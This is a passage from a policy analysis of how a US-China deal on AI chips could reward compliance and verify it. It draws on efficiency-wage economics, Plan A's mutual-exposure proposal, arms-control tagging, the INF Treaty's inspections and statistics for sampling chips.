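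Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, writes out how large the extra pay has to be. With the letters changed to suit a chip deal, it must be at least

(*c*/*q*) × (*r* + *s* + *f*).

Here *c* is what the worker gains by shirking and *q* is the rate at which the employer catches shirkers. The interest rate is *r*, jobs end for reasons other than shirking at the rate *s*, and dismissed workers find new jobs at the rate *f*. In a chip deal, *s* would be the rate at which Washington ends the reward for reasons unrelated to Chinese compliance, and *f* would be the rate at which China finds a substitute for what it lost.

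With *r* at 10% a year, *q* at 20%, and *s* and *f* at zero, the yearly reward has to be worth half the yearly gain from cheating. If *s* and *f* are both 10% instead, it has to be worth one and a half times the gain. For finished chips, *f* may already be high, because Chinese buyers are ordering few of the H200s they could buy. It is probably lower for HBM and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but it will rise as Chinese suppliers improve. A reward China values in 2027 could be nearly worthless by 2032, so a long deal would need a way to replace it.

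### Paying in advance, in stages or by the chip

If Washington pays a lump sum in advance, it has nothing left to withdraw if China cheats. In the repeated condition, *b* is then zero from the second year on and the limit is also zero, so only penalties from outside the deal could deter China from diverting a production line, hiding a fab or switching off features. An advance payment can still buy something that China can't easily undo. For example, Washington could pay once for the full declaration of existing chips, or for fitting network taps in data centres already running.

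Staged delivery withholds part of the reward until inspectors approve the previous stage. Suppose China is to receive ten equal yearly instalments and *d* is 0.9. In the first year, the nine still to come are worth 5.5 instalments today, so a 20% chance of losing them deters cheating worth up to 1.1 instalments. In the ninth year, only one is left and the limit is 0.18 instalments, and in the tenth it is zero. China could build a hidden fab slowly while the instalments came in and start production as the last one arrived.

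Shifting more of the money to later years strengthens the incentive to comply near the end of a deal but can weaken it at the start. The economists Akerlof and Katz studied the same trade-off in careers where firms defer pay, and found that in a variety of simple cases firms do better to pay a premium throughout than to accept shirking early in the contract. For a chip deal, this favours offering a worthwhile reward in the first year and renewing the promise of later stages at each stage, so that none is known to be the last. The 1994 deal with North Korea also promised to deliver fuel and reactors in stages, but it broke down before the reactors were finished.

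Payment per verified chip differs from the other structures because part of its effect doesn't depend on detection. If China values a chip 3 units more without the agreed features than with them, and the deal pays 4 units for each chip that gives a valid attestation, China loses 1 unit by diverting a chip even if nobody finds out. The same calculation applies to leaving the features off or switching them off. The payment could also go directly to Huawei or SMIC, which would give those companies an incentive to comply that a threat against the Chinese state might not.

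Secret production loses China a payment only while production is limited. China loses no payment if the declared fab can already make as many paid chips as the deal allows, or if the secret chips come from a hidden fab and would never have been counted. Payment per chip therefore works well against selective deployment, fairly well against diversion at a fab working at full capacity, and hardly at all against hidden fabs.

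### Supplies that can stop, deposits and snapback

Memory deliveries, replacement chips and maintenance for chipmaking machines come closest to the steady *b* of the repeated condition, because China needs them every year and so always has something to lose. They deter all three routes as long as the supplier can cut off the whole country and not just one plant. China could stockpile in response. A year's stockpile delays the loss by a year, which lowers the limit from 1.8 to 1.62 when *d* is 0.9 but halves it, from 0.2 to 0.1, when *d* is 0.5. An impatient government would therefore gain the most, proportionally, from stockpiling. To prevent it, deliveries should match what declared factories use.

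A deposit avoids much of the problem with impatience. Economics lecturers at Reed College mention an equivalent in employment, where a worker posts a bond when hired and forfeits it for shirking. If China forfeited the deposit as soon as inspectors found a violation, the loss would come all at once, so it would matter less how Beijing valued later years. With *d* at 0.5, a deposit worth eight years of benefits would raise the limit from 0.2 to 1.8.

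Few governments would hand over that much to a rival. Whoever holds the deposit could gain by falsely declaring a violation, and Beijing saw Western governments freeze much of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. A neutral holder and an independent panel to rule on violations would reduce this risk, but they would also slow forfeiture. The panel would need evidence it could show to both sides, and intelligence agencies dislike providing that. A small deposit, forfeited for clear offences such as an undeclared fab, therefore seems more realistic than one large enough to secure the whole deal.

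Snapback, the automatic return of withdrawn restrictions when inspectors find a violation, raises the chance that a finding has consequences but adds nothing to the reward. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in 20% of years, but Washington acts on only half of the findings because a summit is close or the evidence is awkward. The real value of *h* is then 10%, and the limit is 0.9 instead of 1.8. Snapback would close most of that gap, but only if the restrictions still hurt China and the other suppliers, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, reimpose theirs at the same time.

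Ending the benefits after every reported violation also increases the harm from false reports. Suppose inspectors report a violation in 20% of years if China cheats and in 5% if it does not. With *d* at 0.9, the limit falls from 1.8 to about 0.93, partly because China now expects to lose the benefits before long even if it complies. A graduated snapback would do less harm. It might suspend one month's memory deliveries for an unexplained discrepancy and restore the full restrictions only if the discrepancy grew or China refused access.

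### Rewards that help a cheat

A reward can increase what China gains by cheating, as well as giving it something to lose. In the simplest case, a state that receives foreign cash for governed chips can spend the same amount of its own money on a hidden production line, and an audit of the foreign cash would find nothing wrong.

Supplying high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can help China build hidden chips even when every delivery goes where it should. Suppose China can make 1,000 AI processors a month but only enough HBM for 400. Without a deal, it completes 400 chips. Now a foreign supplier provides HBM for 600 declared chips, and inspectors confirm that the agreed features work on all 600. China can put its own HBM into the remaining 400 processors and send them to a secret data centre. The deal would have rewarded full compliance on the inspected chips while enabling 400 hidden ones, as many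 as China could previously have made in total. To prevent this, negotiators would have to count domestic memory as well as imports, and limit the supply to what the declared chips need beyond China's own output.

Rewards of finished chips have a similar effect. If 300,000 imported Nvidia chips take over work that Chinese cloud companies now do on Ascend chips, up to 300,000 Ascend chips become available for other uses. Location checks on the Nvidia chips would not detect this, because those chips would be in their expected locations. Tracing the freed chips would require an account of the Ascend chips, so a reward in foreign chips should depend on features and declarations for domestic chips.

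Paying for each chip made can lead factories to make chips that nobody wants. If the deal pays 4 units for a chip that costs 3 to make, the factory earns 1 unit on each chip, even if the chip is tested and then stored unused. The waste would be tolerable, but the payments would also keep open production lines that would otherwise have closed, and those lines could switch to ungoverned chips if the deal ended. The payer could limit payments to an agreed number of chips or pay for the computing work the chips do. Paying for work would require a tamper-resistant meter, which exists only as a design.

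### Machines, memory or finished chips

Chipmaking machines are mostly a worse reward than memory or finished chips. An installed machine keeps producing for many years, and China would keep it after a violation. Washington could then withdraw only the value that depends on outside help, such as spare parts and visits by the manufacturer's engineers. If a machine's output is worth 1 unit a year and losing that help would cut it by 40%, *b* is 0.4. With *d* at 0.9 and a 20% chance of detection, the machine deters cheating worth up to 0.72 units a year, compared with 1.8 for memory of the same yearly value. The machine also increases the number of chips China could make in secret.

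Leasing the machines would help a little. The manufacturer could keep ownership, install them only in declared fabs and send parts in small quantities. Chinese engineers would still learn to maintain them, and might strip one machine for parts to keep another running. The best argument for offering machines is that Beijing probably wants them more than any other reward. If it would reject a deal without them, offering older machines that make less advanced chips would carry less risk than offering those whose shortage limits Ascend production.

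An HBM stack, by contrast, goes into one package and is difficult to remove for use in another. The supplier can stop the next delivery, and the earlier ones add nothing to China's ability to make more memory. Finished chips fall somewhere between, because they don't make other chips but keep computing after a violation. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A guessed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, China would need to replace about a fifth of an evenly aged stock every year, and a cut-off would take years to have its full effect.

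Renting China computing power in data centres abroad would leave it with even less if the reward were withdrawn, because the provider can end access within minutes and the chips never enter China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses among the benefits that could draw countries into its proposed agreement. Washington has just moved to close this channel to Chinese companies, so reopening it would be a real concession. Beijing might still value it little because it would leave China dependent on foreign providers, but that dependence also makes it a good reward for the country offering it. The less China can build on any of these rewards, the easier the reward is to withdraw and the less China will want it.

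### If Washington may stop paying anyway

Compliance is worth much less to China if the benefits may end even if China complies. Let *s* be the yearly chance that Washington withdraws them for a reason unrelated to compliance, such as a dispute over Taiwan or a new president. China then has to multiply *d* by (1 − *s*). With *d* at 0.9 and *s* at 20%, the result is 0.72, and the limit falls from 1.8 to about 0.51.

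The risk of a cut-off also makes a secret reserve of chips more useful to China. Suppose cheating is ordinarily worth 0.4 times the yearly reward. If Washington delivers rewards reliably, this is far below the limit of 1.8, and China complies. But suppose the reserve would be worth an extra two years' rewards in a year when Washington stopped supplies. A 20% chance of that adds roughly 0.4, so the gain from cheating doubles to about 0.8, while the limit has dropped to 0.51. Cheating is now rational as a hedge, even though China's ambitions haven't grown.

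Beijing would have reason to doubt American promises, since Washington has changed course on chip sales to China several times. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write Plan A, gives two examples from arms control. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal "barely made it two years". Friedman adds that an American president cannot bind the country alone, because Congress controls spending and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

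People in Washington disagree about whether to offer China chips at all. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that China's delegation to the first official AI talks in 2024 wanted export controls lifted. Singer supports talks on extreme AI risks but thinks the United States should reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments in 2026, as it did in 2024. The next administration could easily withdraw a reward that even some advocates of dialogue oppose.

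Legislation would make withdrawal harder, as would contracts with suppliers in several countries. Friedman recommends withdrawal periods, reversible concessions and third parties to resolve disputes. Most of these protections against an unjustified cut-off would also delay a justified one. A six-month notice period, for example, would give China time to adjust if it had complied, but would also let it receive memory for six more months if it had cheated. Requiring notice for political withdrawals, but not after an independent panel had confirmed a violation, would avoid much of this problem.

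American companies could make the reward more credible too, since firms earning billions from Chinese sales would lobby to keep them going. But they would also lobby against stopping sales after a violation. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, cites Nvidia's success in getting export controls on its chips removed as a warning about how hard it would be to carry out a much costlier punishment.

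### Plan A's mutual exposure

Plan A tries to remove the need to trust whoever provides the reward by giving each side some power over the other's computers. The United States and China would declare their AI chips, let each other inspect the data centres and jointly control the supply of new chips. They would publish their AI research and agree not to let AI systems rapidly improve themselves. China's reward would be a slower AI race, access to American methods and a much larger share of the world's computing power.

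Kokotajlo described two ways to make the computers each side adds after signing vulnerable to the other. The first is renewable licensing, in which each country issues the codes that keep the other's new chips running. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another article on Alexander's blog, says the software would eventually let either government halt the chips at any time. The second, cruder safeguard is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a wider war. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy what the other had added, and both would return to roughly the computing power they had before. The proposal calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

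In economic terms, this is a deposit that grows for as long as the deal lasts. It most directly deters a country from openly using its declared data centres for forbidden training. The rival can't switch off chips it doesn't know about, so the deposit deters a hidden fab or a diverted production line only through the threat that the rival could destroy the declared chips in response. The paper estimates that about 98.5% of existing chips would be traced, and so treats hidden ones as a smaller danger. China could defeat the codes through selective deployment, by leaving the shut-off function out of some chips, but the data centres in Canada would still be exposed.

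The threat deters cheating only if the injured country would carry it out, and Davidson doubts that it would. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would strike back. By the same reasoning, the United States would not destroy China's data centres, even if China cheated, because China would then destroy American ones. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy each other's new fabs and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

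Davidson's figures suggest that the threat would also be lopsided. In Plan A the United States holds 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. Each side also stores older chips where the other can't reach them, and the United States has 80% of these to China's 8%. Mutual destruction of the data centres would therefore increase the American advantage from about 2:1 to 10:1. An American president who triggered it would lose a great deal but regain a commanding lead, while a Chinese leader would lose the data centres and fall further behind. On these numbers the arrangement would be a more reliable deterrent to Chinese cheating than to American cheating, and Beijing could work this out before signing.

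The temptation to break out would also grow. Plan A lets computing power increase about a hundredfold by 2033 while holding back software. Using Plan A's own estimate of how computing power affects the speed of AI research, Davidson calculates that a race restarted in 2033 would run 25 times faster than one without the deal, so a year's progress would take about two weeks. Detecting the breach and seizing the data centres might take days, during which the violator could copy its models elsewhere.

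When the interviewer raised Davidson's argument, Kokotajlo partly conceded it. He agreed that the costs would be huge and said they should be, so that neither country would use the threat over a tariff. He also accepted that other countries might be "too chicken to blow up the data centres" if a state pressed ahead with research that was probably safe. He thought countries would hold back only if they judged the danger fairly low, and that even then the world would have gained several years of slower development. For lesser breaches, he would rely on ordinary pressure such as tariffs and export controls.

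That is a fair defence of Plan A as protection against runaway AI, but the threat wouldn't deter small-scale cheating in Chinese chip production. A line making a few thousand ungoverned chips a month would never justify destroying both countries' newest data centres, and Beijing would know it. As both economies came to depend more on AI, Washington would tolerate more cheating before resorting to that punishment. It would have to deter any cheating too small to justify it with smaller rewards that it could suspend.

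Davidson would prefer to stop building computing power and let software advance slowly, so that if the deal collapsed there would be less computing power to race with. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative. He prefers his own version mainly because algorithms can't be forgotten the way data centres can be destroyed, and because extra computing power would let developers use safer but less efficient AI designs. Davidson's version would suit a deal on chips in one respect, since any new advanced fab would be a violation. But China would lose the permission to produce chips that makes a conditional deal attractive to it.

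Other critics worry that the threat of destruction could be used for other purposes. The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that a country whose economy relied less on AI chips could trigger the destruction to weaken its rival. Beijing might also fear that an unstable American president would trigger it over something unrelated. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes before a side resorts to destruction, and experts would disagree about whether a piece of AI research was dangerous, whereas radar can clearly detect a missile launch. Friedman thinks such exposed assets would invite seizure or sabotage during a false alarm, because each side might fear losing its chance to act. Kokotajlo replied to 1a3orn that he would welcome a better procedure, but that even without one, transparency and the threat would improve on the present situation.

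They also disagree about whether China would want the deal. Plan A assumes that Beijing will believe it is losing the race. 1a3orn puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that a confident, rising power would accept such invasive terms to avoid a defeat it does not expect. Kokotajlo conceded that the case for China wanting the deal would be much weaker if China caught up or did not think a few months' lag was dangerous. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control.

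In the discussion of Plan A's announcement, one reader objected that the plan might make the average Chinese citizen much richer while reducing the power of the leaders who would have to sign it. Another replied that losing the race to the United States would endanger those leaders more. In this analysis, *b* is a reward's value to the people who decide whether to cheat. Memory for Huawei is probably worth more to them than a promise of general prosperity.

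In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz collects comments from people who think that China would accept equality with the United States but never permanent inferiority, and that the United States would insist on staying ahead. He writes that if they are right, there is probably no deal both would sign, but that many past agreements looked impossible until they happened. A narrower deal on chips would be easier to reach because it need not settle who leads in AI. It could start with a modest reward for modest features and expand if both sides kept to it.

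### The structures compared

None of these structures alone covers every evasion route. Continuing supplies give China a reason to comply each year, payment per chip gives it a reason to fit the features, and a deposit or snapback increases the penalty if it is found to have violated the agreement. They could work together as long as the count included domestic chips and memory.

| Structure | What China loses if caught | Cheating it deters best | How it fails |
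|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum in advance | Nothing already paid | None, though it can buy one-off acts such as declarations | China takes the money and may spend it on a hidden line |
| Staged delivery | The remaining stages | All three routes in the early years | Deterrence fades as the last stage approaches |
| Payment per verified chip | Payment for each chip outside the count, even without detection | Missing or inactive features; diversion at a full fab | Hidden fabs lose nothing; factories may make unwanted chips |
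| Deposit | The whole deposit at once | Clear violations, such as an undeclared fab | Neither side trusts the holder; false findings become profitable |
| Memory, replacement chips and servicing | Future supplies | All three routes, while China depends on them | Stockpiles, domestic substitutes, and domestic chips freed for secret use |
| Snapback | Relief from earlier restrictions | Any violation that inspectors can prove | False alarms; restrictions that no longer hurt; allies that do not join |
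| Plan A's mutual exposure | Its newest data centres | Open breakout on declared computers | The threat is too costly to use against small or ambiguous cheating |

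## Detecting violations under a conditional deal and under a ban

The threat to withdraw a reward deters cheating only if someone can find the cheating and prove that it broke the rules. A conditional deal makes cheating easier to find than a total ban does, because China would declare its chips and might let inspectors in. But it also makes cheating harder to prove, because most of the chips inspectors saw would be legal, whereas under a ban any forbidden chip is a violation. In the 1980s, arms-control researchers proposed a way to make violations involving missiles and tanks both easier to find and easier to prove, and much of it applies to chips.

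### A clear line or a place to look

*Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) explains why a complete ban on a weapon is easier to verify than a limit on its numbers. If a treaty bans a missile completely, one sighting is clear evidence of a violation. A ban also ends the legal training, testing and repair that could hide illegal missiles or help a country break out of the treaty suddenly. Under a limit, inspectors who see a missile can't tell whether there is a violation without counting the others. They might find thirty missiles at one site in January, forty at a second in June and fifty at a third in December, and still not know whether the total ever exceeded the limit, because the country could have moved missiles between visits.

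Chips are even easier to move than missiles, and a legal chip industry would make violations much easier to hide. Engineers could apply skills they learned on governed chips to ungoverned ones, and suppliers would have no reason to question an order for more wafers.

But a simple ban provides only that clear line. China would declare nothing, so analysts would have no list to compare with what they saw, and inspectors would have no right to enter a fab. Without a baseline count of the chips China already had, even the line would be less clear. China bought several generations of Nvidia chips legally, so anyone who found one of those models would also have to show when it arrived. And if the ban were only an American rule, Beijing would break no promise if SMIC made ungoverned chips.

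Under a simple ban, China could turn inspectors away without breaking any obligation. Under a deal, Baker and colleagues note, the parties could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it as a violation itself. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s is a reason not to infer too much from a refusal, but if the deal defined refusal as a violation, the other side would at least have grounds to suspend a delivery.

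The chance of proving a violation is roughly the chance that outsiders see the ungoverned chips multiplied by the chance that a sighting is conclusive. As an invented example, suppose outsiders have a 5% chance each year of seeing hidden chips under a ban, and any sighting is conclusive. The chance of proof is then 5%. Under a deal that only limits the number of ungoverned chips, they might have a 40% chance of seeing the extra chips but only a 10% chance of recognising them as extra, so the chance of proof is 4%. If the deal made 90% of sightings conclusive, it would be 36%. A government that would be deterred by a 20% chance of being caught might cheat in the first two cases and comply in the third.

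### How a tag turns a limit into a ban

Fetter and Garwin proposed tags to make those sightings conclusive. The monitoring side would make exactly as many tags as the treaty allowed weapons, and each permitted weapon would carry one. Any weapon without a tag would then violate the treaty, whatever the total. In their words, tagging "transforms a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items". Inspectors would not need to count all the weapons at once or know where they all were, so the inspected side would reveal less.

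They illustrate this with 100 untagged missiles hidden in an area where tagged missiles are allowed. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of finding any given missile in that part. Four inspections a year would have an 80% chance of exposing the violation within two years. The number of legal missiles makes no difference, because inspectors only need to find one missile without a tag.

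Violations are much easier to detect if tags can't be copied. In *Tags*, Fetter and Garwin (1990) imagine 20,000 permitted tanks spread over 50 sites, with 10% more tanks added illegally. If the only tag is a painted number, the cheater can paint the same number on two tanks, and inspectors have to find both. They would need about a year for a 50% chance of finding a matching pair if they visited two sites a week and checked 10% of the tanks at each. If the tags can't be copied, a single site visit has a 98% chance of exposing the violation, because any extra tank the inspectors check will lack a valid tag.

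Tagging still has some appeal. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) revisited a version of it for future limits on nuclear warheads.

Tags can stop a cheater from mixing illegal weapons with legal ones. The cheater then has to build a second, secret system for production, storage, testing and repair, which costs more and requires more people to know about the cheating. But tags can't find a hidden stockpile, as Fetter and Garwin say.

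Fetter and Garwin also warn against expecting inspectors to find an untagged weapon. The inspected side controls access, so a cheater would rather make excuses to delay a visit than let inspectors find the proof. The evidence would more likely be a refused inspection, a tampered tag or vehicles leaving a site the night before a visit. They add that tagging could backfire if the world came to accept only an untagged weapon as proof of cheating.

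### Attestation as the tag on a chip

A chip that can sign a message with its own private key already has something like a tag, because an inspector could check the signature against a list of the public keys of all permitted chips. A chip that cannot produce a signature matching a key on the list is untagged. A serial number printed on the case is easier to fake, and inspectors enforcing export controls have already found false ones.

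Fetter and Garwin required that nobody be able to copy a tag, fool the device that reads it, or move it from one weapon to another. Each requirement has an equivalent for chips. For example, copying would mean extracting a chip's private key and putting it in other chips. On-chip security can fail against a determined owner with physical access to the chip, so a deal should not rest on signatures alone.

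An owner could fool the reader by having an ungoverned chip forward the challenge to a governed chip elsewhere and return that chip's answer. To counter this, Fetter and Garwin proposed including coded information about time and place in the reply. Timing would reveal a relay to another province, but not to the next rack. To detect a relay that close, an inspector would have to disconnect the server from its network before testing it.

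To prevent swapping, the tag has to be on a part that the cheater can't spare. Fetter and Garwin point out that a tag on a tank's fender would be useless, because soldiers could unbolt the fender and attach it to one tank after another as they moved the tanks into hiding. A tag on the turret would work, since a limit on turrets is nearly a limit on tanks. For an AI chip, the equivalent of the turret is the processor, and a key on the circuit board beside it would be more like a tag on the fender.

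The hardest question is who would issue the tags. In Fetter and Garwin's scheme the monitoring side makes them, but Huawei would normally create the keys for Ascend chips. If it could add keys to the list freely, it could register more chips than the deal permits. To prevent this, inspectors could close the list at the permitted number and watch each new key being registered at the packaging plant. Alternatively, the key could sit in a separate security processor that both governments had examined, though China would worry about what else was inside. To address the same worry about tags, Fetter and Garwin proposed that the monitoring side supply twice as many as necessary, and that the other side pick half of them at random and take them apart. That would reveal a transmitter or an explosive, but a subtle flaw in a processor would be much harder to find.

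Their scheme might also soften Beijing's objection to foreign tracking. They wanted tags to reveal only what verification required and, above all, to hide the current location of weapons, which an enemy could use for targeting. They suggested giving the full list to a neutral judge who would answer only yes or no to questions such as whether tank 1197 was allowed in zone 11. Cryptography could replace the judge. In a chip deal, an inspector at a data centre in Guizhou could learn that a chip was permitted there without learning where the others were.

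Chips too old to have a suitable key would need a different tag. Inspectors could mark them during a first round of visits, much as Sandia National Laboratories proposed to mark weapons in the 1980s. Sandia's "glint" tag was a serial number covered with glitter paint, which reflects light in a pattern that nobody can reproduce. A mark on a server would also have to seal the case, or the owner could replace the chips inside.

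Chips suit tagging better than tanks do in one respect. An untagged tank can sit in a shed until war breaks out, but an AI chip is useful only while it runs, and it needs electricity, cooling and staff for months. Hiding a data centre is still quite possible, and AI servers are much harder to recognise than tanks because from a distance they look like any other servers.

### What the INF Treaty caught and missed

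The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, combined a total ban with inspections. It covered all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *INF Treaty Text* gives the two sides three years to eliminate them. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The two sides exchanged detailed data, and inspectors made baseline visits in 1988. After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Inspectors could visit only sites listed in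 the treaty.

Even under the ban, inspectors had to tell legal missiles from illegal ones. The factory at Votkinsk in the Urals had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage that left the plant in a similar canister on a similar railway car. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gates around the clock. They were never allowed inside, but they could patrol the perimeter and weigh, measure and scan any railway car big enough to carry a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and have it opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

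If one canister in ten had held a banned missile, inspectors would have had a 57% chance of finding at least one in a year through those eight openings, in addition to anything the scans revealed. The arrangement gave the United States a good deal of confidence while letting the Soviet Union keep its production methods secret, and a chip fab would need a similar compromise. But inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile. A standard carrier for silicon wafers is about the size of a large picnic box and holds 25 wafers, or some 1,500 large AI processors, so gate monitors at a fab would have to check nearly every box.

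The treaty's first known gap was in its baseline. About two years before signing, the Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty would ban, to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany (Arms Control Association, *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s*, 1997). Moscow announced in October 1989 that it had finished destroying its own SS-23s. The United States learned of the transferred missiles only in March 1990, when East Germany said it was destroying some of them (Hyde, *The SS-23 Issue*, 1990). Inspectors hadn't found them because they had no right to visit the places where the missiles were kept.

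Even a clear rule did not settle the dispute. Moscow argued that the transfers came before the treaty and that the three countries had never joined it, while Washington called this bad faith. Bulgaria and Slovakia still held a few of the missiles in 1997. China could do the same under a chip deal by shipping chips to a friendly country before the baseline count. The declaration should therefore cover recent transfers and any chips that Chinese organisations own or control abroad.

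A later violation took longer to establish. Inspections under the treaty ended in May 2001. According to the American account, as reported by the Congressional Research Service, Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. It tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for sea-based missiles, and then at short range from a mobile launcher, so each test looked legal on its own. The United States noticed suspicious activity by 2008 and publicly declared a violation in 2014. Russia denied the violation throughout and displayed the missile's canister in 2019. American officials stayed away because seeing the canister could not establish the missile's range.

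One sighting proves a violation only if the forbidden property is visible. The missile's range was not visible, and neither a processor's computing power nor the state of a feature in its firmware can be seen either. A six-year delay between suspicion and accusation would also be far too long for an AI agreement, because a covert project might need only months.

### Counting what goes into a chip

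Under a deal that permits production, unlike under a ban, China would declare how many chips it made, and inspectors could compare that figure with the materials used. If the numbers of processors, HBM stacks and packages are inconsistent, the declaration is incomplete.

The figures in this example are invented. A fab starts 1,000 wafers in a month, each with room for 60 AI processors, and its yield (the share of processors that work) is 50%. A finished chip takes one processor and four HBM stacks.

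| Stage | Count | Finished chips this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Processors printed on 1,000 wafers | 60,000 | |
| Working processors at 50% yield | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| HBM stacks used at the packaging plant | 96,000 | 24,000 |
| Finished chips declared | 24,000 | 24,000 |

The HBM count is consistent with the declaration, but the fab made 6,000 more working processors than that count implies. They may be in storage awaiting HBM, in which case the company can show them to the inspectors. If it can't, they may have gone to an undeclared packaging plant.

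The company could easily reply that its yield was really 40%, which would mean 24,000 working processors and no surplus. Each percentage point of yield adds 600 processors a month in this example, so inspectors who could only narrow the yield to between 40% and 50% might overlook 72,000 processors a year. Yields also change as a fab gains experience. A wafer can spend about three months on the line, so inspectors would have to compare the wafers started in one month with the output of a later month. They would also have to separate AI wafers from phone wafers, since SMIC can make both on the same lines.

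Inspectors could get around much of this by counting the processors that fail testing, since those still exist. If the yield had been 40%, the fab would have 36,000 rejects. A fab that diverted 6,000 good processors would have only 30,000, and inspectors could notice the shortfall without knowing the yield. The fab could make up the difference by spoiling 100 extra wafers, so inspectors would have to count deliveries of blank wafers too. However, counting rejects would reveal SMIC's exact yield to foreigners. A neutral auditor who reported only whether the numbers balanced would reveal less.

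Domestic memory is a bigger weakness. When the HBM comes from abroad, the supplier's sales records give inspectors a second count that China does not control. ChangXin's output would have no such check. If Chinese firms made 400,000 stacks a month and inspectors could verify the figure only to within 6%, the uncertainty would be 24,000 stacks, just enough to complete the missing 6,000 chips at a secret plant. Memory fabs could also hide HBM by understating their yields or reporting it as ordinary memory, which they make alongside it. Input accounting would therefore become less reliable as China made more of its own HBM.

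How much uncertainty is tolerable depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs. The diverted processors would reach the thousands of chips that concern Baker and colleagues within the first month. Baker and colleagues add that a threshold in the hundreds of thousands might be practical, which the same leak would take years to reach. But the number of chips needed for a given result keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that training becomes about three times more efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A gap that inspectors could safely ignore when the deal began might be enough for a covert project a few years later.

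### Random checks of declared chips

Once chips leave the factory, inspectors can test a random sample to see whether the agreed features work. If a share *q* of the declared chips is bad, meaning that the features are missing or switched off, the chance that *n* random checks find no bad chips is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip, inspectors need about 299 checks if 1% of the chips are bad and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

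These numbers barely depend on the size of the stock, so 2,995 checks would be enough for a million chips of which 1,000 were bad, or for ten million with the same share of bad chips. A check by signed reply over the network takes seconds. Opening a server and examining the processor takes far longer, and a sensible approach in that case, suggested by Fetter and Garwin, is to read the simple number on every item and examine the tag closely on a few.

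Imperfect tests and clustering would both make detection harder than the formula implies. If a test detects only half of the bad chips checked, inspectors need about 598 checks instead of 299. Clustering is a bigger problem, because if all the bad chips are in one of 50 data centres and inspectors visit five at random, they have only a 10% chance of visiting the right one, however many chips they test there.

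Innocent failures would also make violations harder to detect. Suppose 0.1% of chips are bad and another 0.5% fail to answer because they are broken or disconnected. In 2,995 checks, inspectors would expect about 3 bad chips and 15 innocent failures. They would have to follow up all 18, perhaps by giving the owner a week to produce each chip or its remains. Fetter and Garwin warn that a cheater might cause false alarms on purpose before moving illegal weapons, so that the real alarm attracted less attention.

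Inspectors would also need to sample from both the declared list and the racks, just as auditors check a warehouse's books against its shelves and its shelves against its books. A sample from the list can reveal that a chip has disappeared or lost its features, and a sample from the racks can reveal a chip that was never listed. However many samples inspectors took, they would not find chips made in a hidden fab and installed in a hidden data centre, because they could only sample in buildings that China had declared.

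An owner who turns the features on only for inspections would also escape detection. With two days' notice, the owner could switch everything on and pass. Unannounced checks help if switching takes time. If a chip runs without its features for 30% of the day, ten checks at random times have a 97% chance of catching it at least once. But if the owner can restore the features the instant a request arrives, a surprise check over the network won't reveal the violation.

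Inspectors then need a record of what happened between checks. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate for every job they ran, without the owner being able to prevent or delete it. They count turning off a security function as tampering, and list ways to make it leave a trace. Sensors outside the chip could add a second record. If a data centre were secretly doing other work, its declared jobs would look unnecessarily slow, or its chips would draw more power than those jobs required. For Scher and Thiergart, the aim is for the owner to account for enough chip-hours that too few remain for a forbidden project. Most of this technology still needs years of development, and inspectors would have to rely on cameras and seals until then.

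During surprise visits, inspectors can look for chips that send no signals, which remote monitoring can't do. Fetter and Garwin recommend watching the site by satellite just before the visit and, ideally, stopping all movement in and out until it is over. If the owner starts loading lorries when the inspectors' plane lands, that is a reason for another visit.

### Fabs and chip tracking in the main proposals

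Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the fab onwards to searching for secret data centres, because a state could spread its chips over many small sites that are hard to tell from ordinary ones. Fewer than 20 facilities in the world made the most advanced AI chips when they wrote. They propose registering important production sites, placing inspectors and cameras in the fabs, interviewing employees and auditing inventory. Inspectors would check that a fab's capacity matched what had been declared, that its chips had the agreed features and that it made nothing unauthorised. Firms would document every transfer of components along the supply chain, and a central registry would record who owned each finished chip and where it was.

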